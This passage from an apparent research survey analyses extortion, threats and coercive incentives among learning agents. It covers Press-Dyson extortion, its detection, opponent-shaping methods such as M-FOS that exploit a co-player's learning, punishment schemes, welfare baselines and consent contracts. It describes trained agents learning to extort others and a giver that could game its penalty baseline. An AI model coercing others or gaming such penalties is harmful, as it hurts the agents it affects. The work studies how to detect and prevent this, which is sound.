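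Malik (2020), in *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, works through the mathematics with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. The extortioner enforces

extortioner's average score − 1 = χ · (victim's average score − 1),

where χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains 3 points over mutual defection for every point the victim gains. One strategy that does this cooperates with the following probabilities:

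| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

These probabilities all come from one formula. Start from 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected, then add

(1/26) · [(extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 · (victim's payoff − 1)].

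After mutual cooperation, for example, the bracket is 2 − 6 = −4, so the probability falls from 1 to 22/26. Over a long game these adjustments must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The bracket must therefore also average zero, which gives the enforced relationship. This holds however the victim plays. Malik also shows that the victim cannot escape by repeatedly changing its strategy.

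The victim's best response is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the victim averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner about 3.73. (Malik's worked example misprints the victim's score as 29/11.)

Whether this counts as coercion depends on the baseline. A victim that refuses by always defecting ends up in mutual defection and gets 1. Against that baseline, the victim is no worse off if it refuses and gains 0.91 if it complies. This has the structure of an offer, though a hard bargain, since the extortioner takes three quarters of the joint gain. Against a baseline of mutual cooperation, the victim loses 2 if it refuses and 1.09 if it complies, which is the structure of a threat.

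An extortioner that can use only its own moves can't push the victim's payoff below what the victim would get by always defecting. An incentive channel removes this limit. With the payoffs from the fine case, an extortion factor of 3 leaves a fully cooperative victim with about −1.57, whereas the fine leaves it with −3.

A related strategy can hold down a player's reward without pressuring the player to act differently. Malik shows that one player can fix the other's average score at certain values between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, regardless of what the other does. One example fixes it at 7/3, less than the 3 the other player would get from mutual cooperation. Because the other player can't change its average score, it has no reason to choose one strategy over another.

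People's behaviour can also fail to reveal extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated at similar rates with extortionate and generous programs. When the game was long enough and the players knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones.

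### Detecting extortion from a record of play

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed a method for recognising extortion from the players' moves alone. It estimates how often a player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then uses least squares to find the closest strategy that enforces the kind of linear relationship Press and Dyson described. A small fitting error and a fitted extortion factor above 1 together suggest extortion.

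Identifying an extortioner requires both the error and the factor. A player that always defects has an error of only 0.059, but its factor is about −2.9, so it is not an extortioner. A player that always cooperates has an error of 1.235 and a factor of 0.06.

The method allows for sampling error, which an exact test would not. In one 20-round example, an extortioner with a true factor of 2 had cooperation probabilities of 89%, 50%, 33% and 0% after the four outcomes, but it cooperated 100%, 20%, 38% and 0% of the time. From these observed frequencies, the method gives a factor of 1.94 and an error of 0.04.

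Knight and colleagues applied the method to a tournament of 204 strategies. They repeated each 2,000-round match 60 times. For strategies designed with extortion factors of 2, 3 and 4, the median estimates were 2.005, 3.028 and 4.003.

| Strategy | Rank by score | Score per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% | 1.06 |
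| Tit for tat (copies the opponent's last move) | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% | 0.77 |
| Extortioner with factor 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% | 0.02 |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% | 0.06 |

The extortioner won most of its matches but scored near the bottom, because it spent most rounds in mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategies cooperated with one another and extorted some of the weaker strategies. Looking only at a strategy's average error would miss this selective extortion, so it's better to run the test separately for each recipient.

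The method works poorly when the victim always cooperates, because the record then contains no information about how the extortioner responds to defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall rate of cooperation. For the strategy with a factor of 3, this substitution would raise the error from 0 to about 0.41, making the extortion much harder to recognize. They suggest measuring strategies in a noisy environment, where players sometimes make unintended moves. A scripted recipient that occasionally defects would also provide the missing data.

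### Agents that learn to extort

Agents can also discover extortion through training. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS, 2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained an agent to influence how its opponent learns. The agent chooses a policy for a whole episode, the opponent updates its policy, and the agent chooses again. Training maximizes the agent's total reward over 100 of these steps. Like LIO, M-FOS uses the opponent's learning to the agent's advantage, but it has no incentive channel.

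Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS with the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as the fine case. Against an ordinary learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14, while two ordinary learners playing each other averaged −1.98 each. Against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and play the best response, the two agents' payoffs fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as in Press and Dyson's extortion. M-FOS averaged −0.71, about what an extortioner with a factor of 3 would get from a victim that always cooperated.

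Extortion of this kind cannot explain the ordinary learner's average of −2.14, because a player that always defects gets at least −2. M-FOS also exploited the learner's need for more than one update to find its best response to each change of policy. It played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating enough, then switched repeatedly between an extortionate policy and defection. In a game without an incentive channel, an average below the security level (here −2) is therefore a sign that the other agent is exploiting how the recipient learns.

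Whether M-FOS lowered or raised the learner's reward also depended on the algorithm Lu and colleagues used to train it, even though the objective was the same. The learner's result of −2.14 came from a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS averaged −0.745 and the ordinary learner averaged −1.69, which is better for the learner than mutual defection.

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified M-FOS into a method called Shaper. Shaper uses a single network that keeps its memory between episodes, so it can follow the other agent's learning. They tested it in larger games, including the Coin Game, where a player earns 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The table compares the co-player's reward when playing M-FOS or Shaper with its reward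 when playing an ordinary learner. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Method and game | Its own reward | Co-player's reward | Co-player's reward with an ordinary learner | Effect on the co-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 | −0.16 |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | 44.26 | −24.62 | 4.25 | −28.87 |
| Shaper, Coin Game | 4.63 | −3.35 | −0.3 to 0.26 | −3.1 to −3.6 |
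| Shaper, spatial Prisoner's Dilemma | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56 to 6.96 | +14.5 to +15.9 |

Shaper maximized its own reward in both games, but its co-player lost in the Coin Game and gained in the other. Khan and colleagues consider the Coin Game inadequate for studying these methods because simple strategies are enough to shape an opponent in it. The co-player's losses may therefore be weak evidence about more complex environments.

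*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) found that extortion can turn into cooperation. Its learning-aware agents observe many episodes in a row, so they can see how another agent's behaviour changes. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned to extort ordinary learners even when they started by always defecting. But when two of these extortioners trained against each other, both learned to cooperate.

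Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with ordinary learners reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a learning-aware agent gains by moving from defection to extortion against ordinary learners, and that other learning-aware agents then push it from extortion towards cooperation.

Another test used a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can temporarily freeze each other. The learning-aware agent got an ordinary learner to do more of the cleaning and to freeze it less often. The learner still earned more than it did with agents trained by rival methods. The comparison does not show whether it would have earned even more with another ordinary learner.

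Pressure from both sides doesn't always lead to cooperation. Lu and colleagues tested an earlier method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in a version of Chicken where each player loses 100 in a collision. By driving straight, LOLA averaged 0.94 against an ordinary learner, close to the maximum of 1. When two LOLA agents played each other, both tried this and averaged −85.96 each. The mutual fines work better because compliance ends them, whereas a LOLA agent may keep driving straight even when the other player swerves.

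In 2026, Tang and colleagues gave LOLA agents an extra action for punishing each other in the Coin Game. The agents became less likely to take each other's coins but never stopped completely.

### Useful and useless punishment

Tang and colleagues' Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC) adjusts both the size and frequency of punishment. Its defection module gives each possible action a probability that rises with the harm to the punisher. An action counts as a defection if its probability is greater than one divided by the number of possible actions. The size of the punishment is proportional to the action's probability, and the most harmful action gets the full penalty.

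APC punishes every defection at first. It then divides the past into periods and punishes with probability

1 − share of past periods in which punishment failed.

Punishment counts as having failed in a period if defection is still common and has not clearly fallen. This rule keeps the punisher from paying for fines that don't work.

In a public-goods game, each of five agents can contribute 1 to a pool, which is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If each of the other four agents would fine a defector δ, an agent earns more by contributing whenever the total fine, 4δ, is more than 0.4, which means δ must be more than 0.1. In the experiments, all agents cooperated when the fine was at least 0.3. A fine of 0.2 worked only if the punisher gave up no more than 0.4 to impose it. Each agent earns 2 when everyone contributes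 and 0 when no one does, so the threat of a fine benefits every agent that faces it.

Tang and colleagues also used scripted opponents that always cooperated, always defected or acted at random. APC initially punished the defector and the random agent often and spared the cooperator. It then punished the defector less, because the fines had no effect. A version without this adjustment kept punishing, which lowers both agents' rewards and changes nothing. Experimenters testing APC should therefore record punishments from the start, because an average over a long test would understate the initial threat.

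When the agents could learn, the adjustment hardly mattered. In the Coin Game, the collective reward was 24.628 with it and 24.617 without it, because the agents learned to avoid punishment and rarely defected. Punishing the right actions mattered far more, as the game's collective reward fell to 0.010 when the researchers replaced the trained defection module with a random network.

APC also gave smaller penalties for smaller offences. In a modified public-goods game, agents that contributed nothing received the full penalty, those that contributed a little received 79% of it, those that contributed somewhat more received 70%, and those that contributed fully received none.

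CNM, a rival method in the same study, gives agents a bonus for enforcing norms that the group agrees on. In the Coin Game, both agents came to punish every action and collected the bonuses, but they did not learn to collect coins. Equal penalties for every action leave no gap between c and d, so they harm the recipient without giving it a reason to change its behaviour. Agents trained with the penalty method of Schmid and colleagues, which also rewards punishment, earned less collective reward than independent learners in three of the four larger games.

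Punishment can also help a group at the expense of the agents it targets. In Tang and colleagues' Foraging game, most agents collect berries worth 3, but a few special agents can take forbidden berries worth 4. Taking one permanently reduces the value of the ordinary berries to 1. APC stopped the special agents from taking forbidden berries and the collective reward rose, but that total does not show whether the special agents gained or lost. If they lost, the punishment coerced them for the benefit of the others. That might be justified, as with fines for overfishing, but it would differ from the public-goods game, where every agent gained.

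## Testing how far the verdict depends on the baseline

The sign of a welfare effect can depend on the baseline and the welfare measure. A sensitivity analysis shows how much each choice matters. Before training, the experimenter writes down the study's question, the baseline and measure that fit it best, and any alternatives a reasonable critic might prefer. After training, the experimenter computes the effect for every combination of baseline and measure and checks which results keep their sign.

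With the payment of 1.2, the recipient earns −1.8 in total reward and −3 in environment reward. Three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Recipient's reward under the baseline | Effect on total reward | Effect on environment reward | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained baseline | −2 | +0.2 | −1 | 0.83 |
| Frozen switch-off | −3 | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual cooperation | −1 | −0.8 | −2 | 1.67 |

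The last column gives the weight on incentives at which the effect is zero. Compared with mutual cooperation, the payment leaves the recipient worse off on both measures, and no weight up to 1 would change that. Compared with the retrained baseline, the sign of the effect depends on whether the recipient can use the payment.

The grid also shows which disagreements about the baseline would change the verdict. Measured by total reward, the payment goes from beneficial to harmful when the baseline rises above −1.8. Moving the baseline from −2 to −2.5 would leave the payment beneficial, but moving it to −1.7, the average when 30% of baseline runs reach mutual cooperation, would make it harmful. In the fine case, the recipient gets −3 on both measures, so the fine is harmful against any baseline above −3.

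Filling in most of the grid takes little extra compute. The same runs supply both measures, the frozen switch-off needs only evaluation episodes, and the payoff table gives the value of mutual cooperation. Only the retrained baseline requires another set of training runs.

But the results in a grid are not independent, because they all use the same runs with incentives. If chance makes the recipient's average total reward in those runs 0.3 too low, every estimated effect on total reward is also 0.3 too low, and the +0.2 becomes −0.1. Each effect therefore needs its own confidence interval, and agreement among several baselines doesn't make up for having few training runs.

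Research on side effects offers a precedent for the grid. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied penalties that discourage an agent from needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. The penalties compare the current state with a baseline state. The researchers tested three baselines with three measures of the difference and could trace some faults to the baseline and others to the measure. One measure depended only on how hard it was to return to the baseline state, so the penalty for breaking one vase was the same as for breaking a hundred, whichever baseline they used.

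### Multiverse analysis

Statisticians use similar methods when a result might depend on how a researcher handled the data. A multiverse analysis repeats the calculation for every reasonable combination of choices. A specification curve plots the resulting estimates in order of size, above a chart of the choices behind each one. Both methods make it harder to report only the most convenient result.

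Their main weakness is that the researcher still decides which combinations are reasonable. Adding several versions of the frozen switch-off to the grid would increase the share of results that show no harm, without adding any evidence. The methods also tend to treat all the combinations as estimates of the same quantity. Here, the quantity changes with the baseline, so neither an average over the grid nor a count of its signs has a clear meaning. Three of the six effects in the table are negative, two are positive and one is zero, but having more negative effects than positive ones doesn't establish that the payment is harmful.

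The experimenter should choose one pair in advance for the main result and use the others to test how far the verdict depends on that choice. A verdict that holds for every pair may still be wrong if all the pairs share a flaw, such as a recipient that had not finished learning.

### When the giver controls the baseline

A giver can make its incentives look better by making the alternative worse. Suppose the recipient earns 0 in a clean environment and the giver's pollution lowers this to −2. The giver offers to stop polluting for a fee of 1. A recipient that pays gets −1, which is 1 better than the status quo and 1 worse than if the giver were absent. If the giver polluted enough to lower the recipient's payoff to −10, it could charge 9 and still leave the recipient 1 better off than under the status quo, but 9 worse off than without the giver.

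Retraining the agents with no way to charge a fee helps distinguish a sale from a protection racket. If polluting raises the giver's payoff by 0.6, the giver also pollutes in the retrained baseline, so the recipient's baseline payoff is −2 and the effect of the fee arrangement is +1. If polluting lowers the giver's payoff by 0.2, the giver has no reason to pollute unless it can charge for stopping, so the recipient's baseline payoff is 0 and the effect is −1.

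A positive result in the first situation does not show whether the recipient should have had to pay for clean air. So whenever the giver can hurt the recipient through ordinary actions, the grid should include a baseline in which the giver is absent or cannot take those actions.

### Lowering a worker's outside option

Economists have modelled employers who worsen their workers' alternatives. In the model of Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, an employer chooses a level of "guns", which stands for armed guards, confiscated identity papers, favourable courts and other means of coercion. At the same time, the employer offers a contract with wages and punishments that depend on whether the work succeeds. A worker who rejects it gets

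ū − g,

where ū is the worker's outside option and g is the level of guns.

The employer can punish failure at no cost, so it never has to leave the worker with more than ū − g. In equilibrium, the worker accepts and gets exactly that. The contract therefore leaves the worker no better or worse off than refusing would, but g worse off than if the employer had no guns.

Wages are a poor guide to this loss. The employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds, and each extra unit of guns lets it pay 1 less. Guns are therefore worth more to an employer whose workers succeed more often. If g units of guns cost the employer g²/2, it does best by setting g equal to the probability of success. A worker who succeeds 60% of the time is then 0.6 below the outside option, and one who succeeds 90% of the time is 0.9 below it. More productive employers demand more effort and use more guns, so their workers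 are worse off even if they earn higher wages.

The outside option may already reflect coercion by other employers. Suppose an escaped worker meets another coercive employer with probability γ and otherwise earns a free wage ũ. If every employer uses the same level of guns, then

ū = ũ − γg / (1 − γ).

Disarming one employer would raise its worker's welfare by g, while disarming all employers would raise it by g / (1 − γ) if the free wage stayed the same. A baseline that removes only one employer's guns therefore misses half of the loss when γ is one half. An experiment with several givers has the same problem if it switches off one giver's channel and leaves the others on.

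The earlier model in *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe, 1990) shows that threatening pain can be rational and that employers inflict it on people with bad alternatives. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Chwe's employer cannot change those alternatives, so the worker always expects at least as much from accepting the contract as from refusing it. Their model and Chwe's both include punishment, so one could not tell from a record of punishments alone whether the employer had also worsened the worker's alternatives.

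Third parties can also make refusal worse for the recipient. *One Kind of Power* (Basu, 1986) shows how a labourer may agree to an exchange with a landlord that gives the labourer negative utility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that the landlord gets others to ostracize anyone who refuses. Suppose the labourer would get 0 if the landlord could not make this threat, −1 from the deal and −3 if ostracized. The deal is then worth +2 compared with refusal and −1 compared with the no-threat baseline. A learned giver could do the same by rewarding third parties for shunning the recipient, so the experimenter needs to log the incentives sent to every agent.

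### Turning the measure into a training constraint

A designer could also use the measure to train a less harmful giver, by subtracting a penalty for the recipient's losses:

giver's objective = giver's own return − λ · max(0, B − W).

Here W is the recipient's average welfare, B is its baseline, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the giver can fine the recipient but not pay it, and B is −2. Cooperating in one more round lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises a compliant recipient's by 2. If λ is above 0.5, the giver does best by keeping the fine of 1.5 and defecting in half the rounds. The giver then averages −0.5. The recipient averages −2, which is its baseline, so the penalty has removed its loss, but the giver keeps all the gain.

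The result is different if the penalty applies to each round separately. The giver loses λ in every round in which the recipient gets −3, so if λ is above 1, the giver does best by always cooperating, and both agents get −1. Richens and colleagues use a case-by-case penalty like this one, although their agent otherwise maximizes the welfare of the person it affects. In both versions, the penalty has to apply to the giver's ordinary policy as well as its incentive function, because the giver avoids the penalty by defecting less.

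These calculations assume that the giver cannot change B. Under the refusal baseline, however, the giver can lower B by raising the fine. Under the frozen switch-off baseline, B falls to −3 once the recipient always cooperates. Neither baseline therefore penalizes a successful threat. If B is the recipient's recent average, the giver only has to wait for that average to fall.

Krakovna and colleagues show that other baselines can also create bad incentives during training. In one of their examples, a restaurant conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If an agent's penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, which would be an irreversible change. Similarly, a giver penalized for every fall in the recipient's reward since the start might interfere with the recipient's competitors to prevent losses that the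 giver did not cause.

Comparing the present state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. In a second example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A giver has no such reason to take back a benefit when the penalty, like the one above, counts only losses of welfare.

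*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing can cause harm. If the giver runs a pump that keeps the recipient's field dry, the inaction baseline is a flooded field. The giver could charge the recipient almost the full value of the crop to keep the pump running, and the penalty would be zero.

A stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it in a training penalty because it avoids penalizing the same action repeatedly and gives inaction no penalty. But it can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the time of the comparison. When the vase later breaks, it is also broken in the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized. A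 giver whose pollution takes three steps to reach the recipient would escape the penalty in the same way.

Krakovna and colleagues correct this by projecting both states forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and comparing the outcomes. A stepwise baseline also removes any incentive for an agent to undo its earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that undoing them is sometimes desirable, for example to prevent delayed damage.

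The designer can prevent the giver from manipulating B by training separate populations without the channel and fixing B at the recipient's average in those runs. When pollution costs the giver 0.2, the separate populations learn not to pollute, so B is 0 and a giver that charges 1 to stop polluting incurs the full penalty. But if pollution is profitable even without the fee, B is −2 and the giver can charge for stopping without being penalized.

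A fixed baseline can go out of date. If apples become scarce for everyone, the recipient's reward may fall below B through no fault of the giver. The designer can set a separate B for each map or season, provided the giver cannot influence which one applies. Setting B for each state the agents reach would let the giver steer the game into states with a low baseline. Even with a fixed baseline, a giver can raise W with payments the recipient has no use for, so the designer still has to choose the welfare measure carefully.

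### Contracts with a right of refusal

Another way to protect recipients is to let them refuse the incentives before play begins. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they all play the original game.

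Their main example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the worked cases. Under the contract, any player who defects pays the other 1.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1 | −1.5 |
| Player defects | −1.5 | −2 |

Both players learn to cooperate and get −1, as they do when each agent fines the other. Here, however, the victim of a defection receives the money, and the players agree to the fines in advance. Both accept because refusing would leave each with −2.

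Refusing gives the recipient the same −2 it gets in the retrained baseline. A recipient that predicts its payoffs correctly would therefore reject the one-sided fine, and would accept the payment if it can use the payment.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when one agent makes the proposals and can choose from a sufficiently wide range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible joint reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing its policy from any point in the game onwards. The proposer takes the entire gain from the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can propose that both players cooperate and that the recipient pay the proposer 1 on signing, which leaves the recipient with −2 and the proposer with 0.

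The giver in the fine case also gets 0. The right of refusal therefore leaves the recipient 1 better off here without reducing the other agent's reward, because the agents no longer lose reward through one-sided cooperation. The recipient is no worse off than without a contract, but it gets 1 less than under mutual cooperation. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair and suggest limiting the transfers, which might lower the joint reward.

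Agreements to share rewards can divide the gains more evenly. Willis and colleagues calculate the smallest share of its reward that each agent must give to the others to make cooperation the best choice. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, that share is one third if both players give the same proportion. If they each give slightly more, both strictly prefer to cooperate, and each gets −1. The players commit to the agreement once, before the game, so neither can use its moves in the game to weaken the other's position beforehand.

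The right of refusal protects recipients less well in several situations:

- The original game may have several equilibria. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, suppose the agents would cooperate if nobody could propose a contract but would defect after a refusal. The proposer can then charge 2 for signing a contract to cooperate. The recipient gets 1 whether it signs or not, which is 2 less than it would have had without contracts.
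- The proposer may act before making its offer. If it can pollute first, refusing the contract returns the recipient to a polluted environment.
- Several agents may make proposals. Christoffersen and colleagues show that an agent can use one contract to improve what it would get by rejecting a later one, and the joint reward may then fall short of the maximum. An agent might also use an early contract to worsen another's position.
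- The contract may not need everyone's consent. A unanimous veto would protect the three neighbours in the vote-buying example, because any one of them could cancel all the offers. Separate contracts with each neighbour would not protect them.
- The recipient may misjudge what it is signing. An agent that has not learned how a contract will change the others' behaviour can accept one that leaves it worse off.

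Christoffersen and colleagues address this last problem with a two-stage training method. The agents first play under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each contract is worth. The researchers then freeze the agents' play and train them to propose, accept and reject contracts. In this second stage, the method samples two of the agents other than the proposer and uses only their acceptance probabilities, so in a group of eight, five agents don't affect any given decision.

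The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs per setting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best joint result at every group size. The results are reported as each group's total reward, which does not establish whether every agent that signed was better off. An experimenter could test this by comparing each agent's reward with what it earned in the runs without contracts.

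### What to report

Another team needs the following information to reproduce a verdict:

- The environment and its payoffs, including any ordinary actions the giver can use to hurt the recipient.
- Which agents can send incentives and to whom, the smallest and largest amounts, who pays for them, and whether a recipient can refuse.
- The welfare measure, including the weight on incentives and the reason for it, the discount factor, and whether rewards during learning count.
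- The main baseline and the alternatives, with evidence that the experimenter chose them before seeing the results. For each one, the report should state which agents could adapt and whether they started from untrained parameters.
- The learning algorithms, network sizes, number of updates, amount of tuning and stopping rule for each arm, along with any placebo.
- The number of independent runs, their random seeds, and the results of runs that failed or never settled.
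- Each recipient's environment reward and incentives for every run in every arm. With these figures, another team can apply a different weight or baseline without retraining the agents.
- The complete grid, with a confidence interval for each estimated effect and the values of the weight and baseline at which the sign changes.
- The code, the trained policies and the incentive functions, including copies saved while the recipient was still changing its behaviour, and the scripts used to test for threats.
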